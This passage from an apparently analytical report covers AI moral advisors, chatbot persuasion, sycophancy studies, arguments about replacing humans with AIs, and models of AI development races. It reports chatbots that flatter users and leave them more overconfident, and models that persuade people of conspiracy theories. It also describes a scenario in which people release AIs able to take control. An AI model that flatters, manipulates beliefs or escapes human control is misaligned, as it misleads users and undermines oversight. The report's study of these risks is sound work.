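Yudkowsky himself made a good argument against relying on enhancement in a 2008 chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*. He compared upgrading the human brain to turning a living bird, step by step, into something as large and fast as a Boeing 747, and thought it would be easier to build the aeroplane. The comparison is less damaging to proposals that start with embryos, because parents already have children of widely varying ability and nobody has to rebuild an adult brain. But those children would need decades to grow up and train, so the plan would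 depend on a halt in AI development lasting that long. Such a halt would require states to cooperate far more than they do now, before any of the cleverer people were around to help.

Smarter people might also build dangerous AI sooner, a possibility the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers in *Superintelligence* (2014). Cognitive enhancement would probably speed up nearly every kind of research, including work on building more powerful AI and on controlling it. Suppose superhuman AI is ten years away and a method of controlling it is fifteen. If enhancement doubles the speed of both, AI arrives in five years and the method in seven and a half, which is still too late. The method would be ready first only if enhancement sped up the work on control more than one and a half times as much as the work on AI.

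Bostrom gives a reason to expect some such difference. Developers can make AI more powerful by trial and error and by buying better hardware, but controlling a superhuman system would depend more on foresight. This is plausible, although he doesn't show that the difference would be large enough. The effect would also depend on where the clever people worked, since AI companies pay very well and intelligence alone wouldn't lead people to turn down their offers.

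### Two designs for an artificial moral advisor

AI could also help people reason without changing their brains. *The Artificial Moral Advisor* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2018) describes a system that applies its user's own values. As Liu, Moore and colleagues (2022) explain in *Artificial Moral Advisors*, the user would state some principles, and the system would gather the relevant facts and recommend the action that best fits those principles. Moral experts would set a few fixed limits, such as never advising anyone to kill or steal.

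The advisor would have no emotions and would always give the same advice for the same principles and circumstances. Someone who said he wanted to be more altruistic might be surprised to hear that he should give away most of his disposable income. Giubilini and Savulescu hope such advice would lead him to reconsider either his spending or his principles. In *AI as IA*, Erler and Müller (2023) discuss versions that would also monitor the user's body and surroundings, and could warn him that tiredness might be affecting his judgement.

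Lara and Deckers (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, prefer a system that questions its users over one that gives them advice. It would ask users what they meant by their terms, point out gaps in their logic, supply facts and remind them of their limitations, but they would have to reach the conclusion themselves. Lara and Deckers think that users of an advice-giving system would be too passive, because they would only have to decide whether to follow the advice and would not need to understand the reasons for it.

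The two designs would probably affect in-group bias differently. Giubilini and Savulescu's advisor favours nobody unless the user tells it to. If an official told it that his country's interests came first, it would help him pursue them more consistently. A Socratic assistant could ask whether he would accept the same argument from an official in a rival country. Singer thinks reasoning widened people's concern in a similar way. Such questions would work only if the official cared about having a good answer and kept using the program.

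### Why good advice might change little

Liu and colleagues, who include Shannon Vallor, doubt that a user could give the advisor a suitable set of values at the start. People weigh their values differently in different situations, and events can change those values suddenly. Their example is watching the video of George Floyd's murder. An advisor that kept applying the user's old values would give outdated advice. They also think this flexibility is often useful, so a system that treated every change as an error would remove something people need.

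Fixed limits raise problems too. A rule against racial discrimination could conflict with a user's wish to support minority-owned businesses, and a ban on violence would rule out tackling an armed attacker. Giubilini and Savulescu acknowledge such cases but think they are rare, to which Liu and colleagues reply that values conflict every day.

Their most serious objection is that the system gives its user no new motive to follow its advice. People tend to accept information that fits their existing views and attack information that doesn't, and Liu and colleagues cite research in which education and general knowledge did not reduce this tendency. That finding is a problem for Harris too, because it suggests that knowledge alone does not make people reason more fairly. If users accepted only the advice they liked, and the system learned from their choices, it would gradually come to reinforce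 the views they already held.

People might also lose the habit of making moral judgements for themselves. Liu and colleagues think a good human mentor eventually steps back and lets the student decide, while an AI adviser would always be available. They are more hopeful about narrow uses, such as helping doctors with ethical dilemmas, because doctors already share a set of professional principles. Even so, doctors who relied on the system too heavily could lose their own skill.

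### What happened when people talked to chatbots

By 2024 researchers could test some of these worries on real systems. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. Participants then exchanged three rounds of messages with either GPT-4 Turbo, instructed to argue against the theory, or a model that discussed something unrelated. The conversations averaged about eight minutes. Those who discussed their theory lowered their belief in it by about 20 percent on average, and the effect was just as large two months later. Roughly a quarter of them ended up below the midpoint of the belief scale.

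This result is better than the psychology of motivated reasoning would suggest. The researchers think the model succeeded because it could answer each person's own evidence. In a later experiment, the effect largely disappeared when they stopped the model from using facts. But participants were changing their minds about events such as the moon landings, which is different from coming to care more about strangers. A similar dialogue might correct a false belief about a rival country's intentions, though those are harder to check than a moon landing.

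The same method can also spread false beliefs. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues had 2,724 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure of with GPT-4o, which was instructed to argue either for the theory or against it. A version without the usual safeguards raised belief when arguing for the theory about as much as it lowered belief when arguing against it, and the standard version had similar effects. Participants rated the model more highly when it argued for the conspiracy. A second, corrective conversation reversed the increase in belief, and instructing the model to use only accurate information made it much less effective at spreading the theories.

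AI can also help groups to agree. Researchers at Google DeepMind built a mediator called the Habermas Machine, after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, and tested it with more than 5,000 people in Britain (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024). Members of small groups wrote down their opinions on a political question. The system drafted several group statements, predicted how each member would rank them, and chose one with broad support. Members then criticised the chosen statement, and the system revised it.

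Participants preferred the AI mediator's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time. Their views also moved closer together, which did not happen when people exchanged opinions without a mediator. The revised statements took account of criticism from minorities within the group. But the system did not check facts, and a group from one country could agree on something that was bad for foreigners. A mediator for the United States and China would have to predict what both sides would accept, and neither government would likely trust a system the other had built.

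### Flattery

The chatbots in these studies followed researchers' instructions to challenge people or to find common ground, but most people use chatbots that companies have trained to please users. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared the replies of 11 AI models with people's replies to similar requests for advice. The models approved of users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating somebody. The study also gave the models posts from an online forum where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the writer in about half of these cases.

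They then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering model or one that disagreed more readily, over eight rounds of messages. Those who talked to the flattering model were about 25 percent more convinced they were right, and about 10 percent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the flattering model more, rated its answers more highly and were more inclined to use it again.

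Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) found something similar for politics in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. Across three experiments with 3,285 participants, short conversations with flattering chatbots made people more extreme in their political opinions and more certain of them. Chatbots that disagreed had the opposite effect, but people preferred the flattering ones and considered them unbiased. Flattery also made participants more likely to rate themselves above average on qualities such as intelligence and empathy.

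This is the best direct evidence that present systems can make people more self-centred, and it suggests that the flattering ones do. Their users gave more weight to their own side of a quarrel and less to the other person's. The effects may be small in daily life, since the researchers measured people's intentions soon after a single conversation and did not check whether they later apologised. Nobody has shown what years of such conversations do. Still, the results are close to what Liu and colleagues predicted. A system that told users it was flattering them would probably do less harm than one they believe to be impartial.

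Flattery from chatbots could matter more for the few people who make the main decisions about AI. An executive who asks a chatbot whether his company is more responsible than its rivals, and so ought to win the race, may get a well-argued yes. Nobody has tested this on executives. They already have subordinates who tell them what they want to hear, so an AI system willing to disagree might be useful to them.

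### Who controls the advice?

Companies could train their systems to disagree more, and the experiments suggest that this would work, but companies have a commercial reason not to because customers prefer flattery. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days after users complained that it praised almost anything they said. The company explained that it had given too much weight to users' immediate reactions. Public embarrassment can correct extreme flattery, but milder flattery is harder to notice and more pleasant to receive.

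Users who want a Socratic assistant can ask a chatbot to challenge them. But the people who ask for criticism are probably not the ones who need it most, which is also a problem with voluntary moral enhancement. Liu and colleagues borrow an example from Jean-Paul Sartre, in which a young man who goes to a priest for advice has already partly chosen the answer by choosing that priest. People can choose a chatbot in the same way.

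Companies and governments that control the advice can also use it to influence what people believe. Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, points out that engineers decide which values today's systems follow. Liu and colleagues fear that a state could use a moral advisor to make its citizens conform. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, ran experiments with nearly 77,000 people in Britain to measure how much 19 models could influence their views on 707 political issues. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51 percent more persuasive, and between 36 and 42 percent of the original change in opinion remained a month later. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

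Erler and Müller note that a company could program an AI advisor to nudge users towards whatever benefited the company or its partners. They recommend certification, and want the advisor to give detailed reasons for each recommendation. If companies chose and paid their own certifiers, certification would have the same conflict of interest as the audits in Gujarat. Detailed reasons give users some protection against bad arguments, but less against a system that argues better than they do.

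AI advice on AI policy is an especially difficult case because the companies that supply the advisors have a large stake in what users conclude. A national government could also favour systems that told its citizens their country had to win the AI race. Open models that people can inspect and run would weaken company and government control over the advice, but they would also let anyone remove the safeguards. If the most capable systems ever acquired aims of their own, people who had learned to rely on their moral advice would find it hard to notice.

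## The case for leaving human partiality alone

The writers discussed so far all treat selfishness and group loyalty as problems, even those who would rather work around them than change them. Others think people should keep at least some of their partiality. They fear that people who gave it up might hand the world to machines, that altering moral traits could do unexpected damage, or that stronger moral motives would make some people more dangerous.

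### From equal concern to human replacement

AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) warns that impartial compassion could lead people at AI companies to risk human extinction. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s*, names its author as Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety. The essay is about total utilitarianism, the theory that people should produce the greatest possible sum of wellbeing, counting the pleasure and suffering of every sentient being equally. It reasons as follows:

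1. If AI systems can feel pleasure and pain, their wellbeing matters as much as anyone else's.
2. AIs might get far more pleasure than humans out of the same amount of electricity, and there could be far more of them.
3. Giving resources to AIs would then produce the most wellbeing, even if humans went without.
4. People who accept this would probably choose a future full of happy AIs over one that kept humans safe, if they could not have both.

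In the essay's scenario, the public votes to keep humans in control of society. Utilitarians who thought this would sacrifice too much AI happiness might release AIs able to take control, and accept some risk that humanity would die out.

People other than critics also take these ideas seriously. The Effective Altruism Forum's *Discussion Thread* for a debate on existential risk defined "we" as intelligent life originating on Earth, explaining that most of the value in expected futures is probably in worlds where digital minds flourish. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* (Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2025) reviewed three recent books on the moral standing of animals and AI. It found that all three endorse principles that invite a drastic demotion of human interests, then play down how radical the results could be.

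### Where the reasoning can fail

A strictly impartial person can't dismiss a sentient AI just because it is a machine. But people can cooperate with a rival country without being that impartial. They could value all humans equally and still put humans before AIs. Singer would ask them to justify favoring their own species. They could answer that other people certainly have feelings and AIs may not, although this answer would fail if scientists found good evidence that AIs do.

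The reasoning also depends on the idea that creating happy beings is as good as making existing ones happy, which many philosophers reject. An AI that nobody builds does not miss out on anything, whereas eight billion people would lose their lives if humanity were replaced. Someone who rejects the idea can treat all existing beings impartially and still have no reason to fill the universe with new ones.

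Even a total utilitarian can question the factual assumptions. AIs might feel nothing, or they might suffer. An AI that escaped its developers' control would pursue whatever aims it had, which might not include anyone's happiness. So people who would welcome happy successors also have reason to wait until developers can control what they build.

The most useful published answer comes from a paper the essay criticises, *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, by the philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom. They consider giving AIs 99.99 percent of all resources and humans 0.01 percent. A total utilitarian would lose almost nothing by agreeing to this split. Most other people might find it nearly as good as keeping everything, because AI could make the world so much richer that even 0.01 percent would be enormous. Shulman and Bostrom see uncertainty about which moral theory is right as one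 reason to prefer such a compromise.

AI Frontiers compares the human share to a terrarium and replies that nobody can control the future precisely enough to guarantee it. This is a fair objection to anyone certain of total utilitarianism, who would have to let humanity die out if protecting it cost 1 percent of a future full of blissful AIs. But the objection is to certainty about one demanding theory, and it gives Americans no reason to care less about people in China.

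### How common are such views at AI companies?

The essay's figures come from Andrew Critch, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley. He estimates that about 10 percent of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they expect AI to be morally superior, and that another 5 percent accept it because they expect AI to be fitter for survival. The essay cites no survey to support these estimates. It also treats the 10 percent as utilitarians, although someone could expect AIs to behave better than humans without expecting them to be happier.

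The essay's evidence that utilitarians have influence consists mostly of marriages, a shared house and other ties between Anthropic's staff and effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible. Such ties are weak evidence of what anyone believes, and the essay acknowledges that possibly none of the people it names endorse human extinction.

Critch's 5 percent resemble the accelerationists, who see superhuman AI as humanity's rightful successor and want intelligence to spread. The computer scientist Rich Sutton has said that "we should not resist succession". Accelerationists did not reach this view through compassion, so discouraging impartial compassion would do little to change their minds.

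The essay suggests that once AI can do more of the AI research, the US government should block utilitarians' influence inside AI companies. Officials would then have to judge which moral beliefs an engineer may hold, which raises the same worry as Persson and Savulescu's God machine. A law against handing control to an AI without public consent would be better, because it would apply to utilitarians, accelerationists and people who only want to get rich.

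### Care weighted by connection

The essay's alternative to utilitarianism is Eigenism, which Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, sets out in full. A person following it would try to maximise

S = c₁w₁ + c₂w₂ + c₃w₃ + …

where each w is the wellbeing of one being and each c is that being's connectedness to the person. The formula resembles the one Böhm and colleagues used, but with a separate weight for everyone. An egoist sets c at 1 for himself and 0 for everybody else, and a utilitarian sets it at 1 for everyone. Hendrycks thinks the right weights lie in between.

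He measures connectedness by treating a person's identity as pieces of information, such as memories, relationships and traits. In the simplest version, everyone who carries a piece gets an equal share of its weight. Suppose 70 percent of a woman's identity is hers alone, 20 percent is shared only with her husband, and 10 percent is shared with a billion other people. Her own weight is about 0.8 and her husband's is about 0.1. Each of the billion others gets about 0.0000000001, so she counts for eight billion times as much as any one of them.

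Those numbers are invented, but Hendrycks's own illustrative estimates lead to a similar result. *Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible*, a post on the blog Bentham's Bulldog, calculates from his estimates that a person's own interests count for about 360 billion times as much as a foreign stranger's. If the other eight billion people on Earth were all foreign strangers, their interests together would count for about a forty-fifth as much as that one person's. The post objects that one person's enjoyment of a meal would then matter more than feeding everyone in India.

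It also argues that the theory gives the wrong reason for loving one's family. Parents usually help their children for the children's sake, but under Eigenism children matter because they carry part of the parent. If a stranger's child happened to be more like the parent than the parent's own child, the parent should, under the theory, save the stranger's child first.

Eigenism does not reliably protect humanity either. Hendrycks hopes that AIs will come to care about people with whom they share a long history, but by the same formula people would care about those AIs. If an AI assistant were sentient and shared 1 percent of the woman's identity with her alone, its weight would be 0.005, or 50 million times that of one of the billion strangers. The theory is meant to stop people from replacing humans with AIs, but it could lead her to save her assistant before a crowded city abroad.

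Ordinary partiality is much less extreme than this. Participants in Romano and colleagues' experiment favoured their compatriots only slightly. A better defence of loyalty to humanity would let people give extra weight to those close to them but still require them to take every human life seriously.

### Can anyone safely adjust a moral trait?

The philosopher Nicholas Agar accepts that people may need to behave better, but doubts that drugs or genetic changes could make them do so. He says in *Moral bioenhancement is dangerous* (2015) that "moral worsenings are the almost inevitable result" of trying to improve moral motives significantly by biomedical means. He accepts that the idea of a treatment giving everyone the psychology of an environmentalist such as Rachel Carson is coherent. But he thinks a pill is unlikely to improve judgement directly. It would instead strengthen one of the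 capacities that good judgement depends on, and upset the balance between them.

These capacities include empathy with people close to us, empathy with people in general, reasoning, and commitment to acting on one's conclusions. Drake (2016) explains in *Is Moral Bioenhancement Dangerous?* that Agar thinks too much of any of them is as bad as too little. In one of his examples, a mother steals a dialysis machine from a hospital and sells it to pay for a better education for her child. Her strong empathy for her child has overwhelmed her sense that other people's needs count too. Agar also imagines enhanced people who become terrorists because they are exceptionally good at following moral arguments and acting on them.

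Drake replies that Agar leaves no room between normal and excessive empathy. Empathy varies by degree, so a person could gain some and still be within the normal range. Women have more empathy than men on average and give more to charity, and nobody thinks this makes their moral judgement worse. Archbishop Desmond Tutu had extraordinary empathy, even for the white guards and officers of apartheid South Africa.

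Drake also doubts that normal judgement deserves so much trust. He describes a parent who spends an extra $40,000 to send a child to a slightly better university. At $14.21 per child, the same money would have vaccinated 2,815 children in sub-Saharan Africa against several dangerous diseases. Most people would consider this choice normal, but Drake thinks it could do far more harm than stealing the dialysis machine.

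Drake shows that Agar has not justified the words "almost inevitable". But Tutu's empathy developed together with his judgement over a lifetime, and a drug that gave someone the same empathy overnight might not give them the same judgement. Drake does not claim that moral bioenhancement is safe.

Fabiano's Oxford thesis, *Probing the risks of moral enhancement* (2018), which Savulescu supervised, gives a more detailed account of what could go wrong. It considers technological changes to general traits such as empathy and cooperativeness, either large changes in individuals or smaller ones across much of a population. Fabiano argues that these traits are unusually complex, because evolution built them out of older traits and many historical accidents then shaped them. He also argues that they are fragile, meaning that the results of changing them are likely to be further from what people expect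 than if they changed, say, memory or endurance.

Fabiano's main example is cooperation. He cites research in which groups that cooperated most internally tended to cooperate least with other groups. A drug that made individuals more cooperative could therefore worsen relations between countries. Trying to remove group bias could also go wrong. In studies Fabiano cites, people with little group bias were mostly individualists who cared about their own payoffs.

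Fabiano also relies on the disputed evolutionary models of parochial altruism, and Böhm and colleagues later found a link between generosity and tolerance that makes the problem look less severe. But a correlation across people does not show what a drug would do to any one of them. Persson and Savulescu themselves doubt that biomedical means could spread people's concern more evenly, which suggests that Fabiano's worry is reasonable.

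### Changes that people might not want to undo

A person whose values have changed may also want to change them further. Fabiano imagines a man called Steve who hates violence but sometimes feels violent impulses when he sees injustice. Steve takes a pill to become less aggressive, and now finds violence even worse. He takes another to get rid of his remaining doubts. After enough pills, he decides that no amount of happiness can make up for the violence in the world, and comes to favour human extinction, which would have horrified him before he took the first pill.

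In another version, Steve takes only one pill. It makes him less angry about world poverty, so he does less about it. He could reverse the change, but he no longer wants to, because anger now seems too much like violence.

Fabiano considers an objection drawn from Thomas Douglas's work. People who have tried a mild change usually understand it better than those who haven't, so their wish to go further may be evidence that they should. Fabiano answers that their wish isn't good evidence if the change has biased their judgement. He is right, but this bias is easier to manage with some treatments than others. If a drug wears off, people can decide about the next dose while they are back to normal, and doctors can set a maximum in advance. Fabiano recommends limits and a way of reversing changes. Neither precaution would help much with genetic changes, because a person can't stop them as they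 could stop taking a drug.

Education can also change people in ways they don't want to undo. Someone who becomes a pacifist through reading, for example, rarely wants to be less of one. Fabiano thinks education is safer because its effects are limited. This is probably true of most schools, although the Nazi manual for teachers shows how badly moral education can go when one government controls it.

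Allen Buchanan's *Beyond Humanity* (2011) gives a more general reason for optimism. Living things often have several ways of doing the same job, and many of their parts can change without affecting the rest, so a small alteration seldom ruins the whole. Fabiano replies that evolution protects organisms only against dangers they have met repeatedly, and no animal has ever had to survive redesigning its own motives. He adds that moral judgement depends on many connected parts of the brain, so changing one part is more likely to affect the others.

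Fabiano still does not recommend leaving people as they are. He grants that human morality evolved for conditions very different from today's and is already in a precarious state. He thinks using technology to improve moral traits would be extremely desirable if it kept them in balance and preserved people's identities. His thesis is therefore a better argument for slow, reversible trials than for doing nothing, though those trials might not finish before advanced AI arrives.

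### Zealots with stronger consciences

A safe treatment that worked as intended could still make some people more dangerous. Torres (2017) argues in *Moral bioenhancement and agential risks* that such treatment could reduce the threat from some kinds of malicious people and significantly increase the threat from others. Persson and Savulescu fear people who would use a terrible weapon, but such people are not always selfish or cruel. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had doctors and scientists among its members. Its leader taught that killing people could benefit their souls. A drug that made a believer less selfish might only have made him more willing to risk his life for the sect.

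An invented example shows how this could cancel out the benefits. Suppose there are 800 would-be attackers. Half want to hurt people out of cruelty or resentment, and the other half think mass killing is right. A treatment reforms 200 people in the first group. But it also gives 200 others, who think mass killing is right but had been hesitant, the courage to act, so the total is still 800.

Nobody knows the real numbers, and the result would depend on what the treatment changed. A zealot, like the racist in Andersson's reply, would become worse if he were more committed to his beliefs, but a greater reluctance to hurt anyone might restrain zealots as well as sadists. Persson and Savulescu could also say, as they did in 2016, that good moral enhancement includes better reasoning. But they would then need a way to change what zealots believe, and a drug is unlikely to provide one.

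Torres concludes that moral bioenhancement should be either compulsory or unavailable to the public. A voluntary programme looks risky if it mainly attracts people who already take morality very seriously, because some of them will be fanatics and cruel people will stay away. But a compulsory programme would treat the fanatics too, and it would be very hard to enforce. It might be more sensible to let doctors treat specific problems, such as violent impulses, in patients who want help and whose beliefs are not dangerous.

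Stronger convictions could also be dangerous at an AI company. An engineer might be sure that happy AIs deserve to inherit the Earth, or that only a violent attack on a data centre can stop them. In either case, ordinary self-interest, such as wanting to keep a job and stay out of prison, may protect everyone else.

### Which kinds of partiality are worth keeping?

The fear of replacement is a reason to put humans before machines. People in rival countries can share this loyalty to humanity, so it does not require anyone to favour their compatriots. It could weaken national rivalry, because an official who put humanity first would worry more about either country losing control of its AI than about the other country getting ahead. Eigenism would also defend loyalty to family and nation, but only by giving foreigners almost no weight.

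Agar and Fabiano object to particular ways of changing people. If they are right, governments should be wary of drugs and gene editing but could still use schools, contact between groups and better institutions to reduce bias. Torres gives a reason to keep some of the caution and self-interest that stop people from acting on extreme beliefs. This limited defence of self-focus would not excuse an executive who cut safety work to get rich.

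None of these writers gives a good reason to preserve hostility towards rivals. Even David Miller, a philosopher who defends special duties to compatriots, thinks countries must respect the basic rights of foreigners. Giving up hostility would also be much less demanding than becoming fully impartial. In the hypothetical race between two AI developers, a much smaller fine would guarantee caution if the rivals merely stopped enjoying each other's losses.

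## How much do self-interest and group rivalry add to the danger from AI?

Hostility makes rivals harder to restrain, but a race between AI developers could be dangerous even without it. One way to measure how much motives matter is to vary them in a model while holding everything else constant. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents such a model of an AI race. Its results are exact, but nobody knows which input values fit the real world.

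### A model of the race

In the model, n teams compete to build the first advanced AI. Each has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winning team's s is the probability that its AI works as intended. Otherwise, the AI causes a disaster.

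Each team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case, no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research in 2013, because developers knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. All the teams are then in the same position, so they settle on a level of safety that none of them wants to change. To find that level, suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε.

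- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Each time it wins instead of a rival, it gains s − s(1 − e), which is se. The expected gain is εse/µ.
- It would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases a disaster is now more likely by ε. The expected loss is ε/n.

The gain and the loss are equal when

s = µ/(en)

If this is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. The risk of disaster is 1 − s. The table shows the risk when µ = 0.5, meaning a team gains twice as much by dropping every precaution as it could from the largest possible lead in capability.

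| Enmity | Two teams | Five teams | Two teams that know both capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.42 |

With two teams, halving enmity from 1 to 0.5 cuts the risk from 0.75 to 0.5, and halving it again removes the risk. With five teams, the first halving only cuts the risk from 0.9 to 0.8. Merging the five teams into two would cut it more, from 0.9 to 0.75, even if enmity stayed at 1. Merging the teams and halving enmity would cut it to 0.5. The technology can matter more than either enmity or the number of teams. If µ were 2 or more, two teams with the greatest enmity would still take full precautions, because cutting corners would gain them too little.

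The last column shows what happens if both teams know who is ahead and the size of the lead, Δ. The team behind can overtake only by being less safe than the leader by more than Δ. The leader therefore chooses the safety level s = Δ/e, the highest at which its rival would not find overtaking worth the extra risk. If the lead is tiny, the leader has to drop nearly all its precautions, even when enmity (e) is low.

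Armstrong and colleagues concluded from their model that information makes races more dangerous. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, generalised the model by adding luck, so that the team with the higher score might still lose. They found that states compete less when they discover they are far apart in capability, but cut safety drastically when they discover they are close. If a small lead almost guarantees victory, publishing both sides' capabilities is riskier than letting each side know only its own, but otherwise it is safer.

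### Selfishness and hostility in the model

Ordinary selfishness produces enmity even without hatred. The formula that Böhm and colleagues used can separate selfishness from hatred, although Armstrong and colleagues did not do this. Suppose two teams race under the conditions in the table's second column. The winner gets 1 and the loser gets 0.5 after a safe race, and both get nothing after a disaster. A purely selfish team values its own victory at 1 and its rival's at 0.5, so its enmity is 0.5 and the risk is 0.5.

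If each team also dislikes the other slightly, it might give the other's payoff a weight of γ = −0.2. It then values its own victory at 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 and its rival's at 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Enmity is 1 − 0.3/0.9, or about 0.67, and the risk rises to 0.63. If the teams feel mild goodwill instead, with γ = 0.2, enmity is 0.36 and the risk falls to 0.31. In this example, selfishness accounts for most of the danger, and hostility makes it somewhat worse.

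An agreement to share the proceeds could reduce the risk as much as a large change in motives would, if both sides trusted it. If the loser gets nothing, purely selfish teams have an enmity of 1 and the risk is 0.75. If the loser gets three quarters of what the winner gets, the same teams take full precautions.

### If only one team changes

This model can be used to test the worry that an enhanced society would be at its rivals' mercy. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, so the case below is this report's own calculation from their assumptions. Team 1 has enmity e = 0, team 2 has e = 1, and µ = 0.5. Neither team knows its own or the other's capability, but each knows the other's enmity.

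Let d = s₁ − s₂, the amount by which team 1 is safer. Team 1 wins only if it is more capable than team 2 by more than d, which has a probability of (µ − d)²/(2µ²). It doesn't mind who wins, so it just wants the winner to be safe. The chance of a safe outcome is s₂ plus d times the chance that team 1 wins, and team 1 therefore maximises

d(µ − d)²/(2µ²)

This is largest when d = µ/3, which gives team 1 a 2 in 9 chance of winning. Team 2 cares only about winning safely. Adding a little safety helps it in the 7 out of 9 cases where it wins, but also makes it lose more often. The two effects balance when s₂ = 7µ/6.

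With µ = 0.5, team 2 chooses a safety level of about 0.58 and team 1 chooses 0.75. The risk of disaster falls from 0.75 to about 0.38, although only team 1's values changed. Team 1 now wins 2 races in 9 instead of half of them. But because its rival has also become more careful, it wins safely in 17 percent of races instead of 12.5 percent, so it is better off even by its old values.

That last result depends on the rival knowing about the change. If team 2 still believed that team 1 had an enmity of 1, it would keep its safety at 0.25. Team 1 would then choose 0.42, the risk would fall only to 0.71, and team 1 would win safely in 9 percent of races. A country that made its leaders less hostile would need to convince its rival that it had done so. It might also have trouble persuading its own citizens to accept winning 2 times in 9.

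### What the model leaves out

These figures are not forecasts, because nobody has measured µ or e for real developers and the model simplifies a great deal. It assumes that all teams suffer equally from a disaster, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out, though a real accident might mostly harm the country where it happened. In the model, teams make a single choice and know exactly how dangerous it is. They can't decide to build nothing, and none of them hates a rival enough to prefer a disaster to its success. The model also assumes that the losing team's conduct has no effect on safety. When Emery-Xu and colleagues dropped that last assumption, they found that races became more dangerous the more the eventual loser could affect safety.

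Enmity can also change the effect of other policies. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models a leading state and a lagging rival. If the two are only moderately adversarial, the lagging state does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. If they are highly adversarial and the gap is fairly small, the lagging state is willing to cut corners to gain an advantage, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. Applied to AI, this suggests that holding back a rival, as the United States is trying to do by limiting chip sales to China, could make the world safer or more dangerous depending on how hostile the two sides are. The paper also finds that making a technology safer can partly or wholly backfire, because states become more willing to use it.

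### Races without ill will

Several economists have recently modelled AI races in which nobody wishes anyone harm. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that even an enormous danger may not deter the participants. If a disaster would harm both sides equally and is equally likely whichever side deploys first, a developer that expects its rival to go ahead anyway faces the same danger whether it deploys or waits. Only the prize then affects its choice. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions in which developers deploy even though they expect to lose by it, and shows that this region grows as the potential disaster gets worse.

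The argument makes the strong assumptions that the loser gets almost nothing and that waiting does not make a disaster less likely. Tan contrasts it with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the two sides choose before the race starts. In that model, restraint by both sides can be stable if the harm from losing control of AI exceeds the advantage of being first. Fear of disaster may therefore be more useful before a race than during one.

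The number of competitors also matters in these models. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, they put more of those resources into speed. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though they expect to be worse off if they succeed. This collective action problem arises without any malice.

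But self-interest does not always lead to a race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) describes two profit-seeking firms whose AI may become more advanced than safety researchers can handle. A disaster would permanently end both firms' profits. If the firms are equally advanced and not too far beyond what researchers can handle, both pause until safety research catches up, but if they are further beyond it, they race. They are more likely to pause when the danger is greater and when they care more about future profits. So an executive who thinks only of the next quarter may be more dangerous than an equally selfish one who plans twenty years ahead.

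The developers in these models are self-interested, but they don't hate their rivals. A developer in Tan's model who valued a rival's gains as much as its own would lose nothing by waiting. On this theoretical evidence, a race can be avoided without people becoming warmer towards their rivals, but developers' concern for their own payoffs causes much of the damage.

### A race in the laboratory

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 people played a simple version of such a race in pairs, each acting as a company developing a technology. In every round they chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The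 leader at the end won 100 units of experimental money, which the two players split if they tied.

Unsafe choices increased the chance that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. For a player who chose unsafe development every time, that chance was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the condition. In a race of average length under the 90 percent condition, two players who were always safe would earn 59 units each, while two who were always unsafe could expect about 7 each. Participants still often chose unsafe development in that condition.

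Both hypotheses that the researchers had registered in advance failed. Participants behaved no more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and those who were more willing to gamble in a separate test were no more likely to choose unsafe development. When the researchers then looked for other patterns, the clearest was that participants tended to copy their rivals. Among participants who had just chosen safety and were level in the race, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 80 to 90 percent higher if the rival had just made one.

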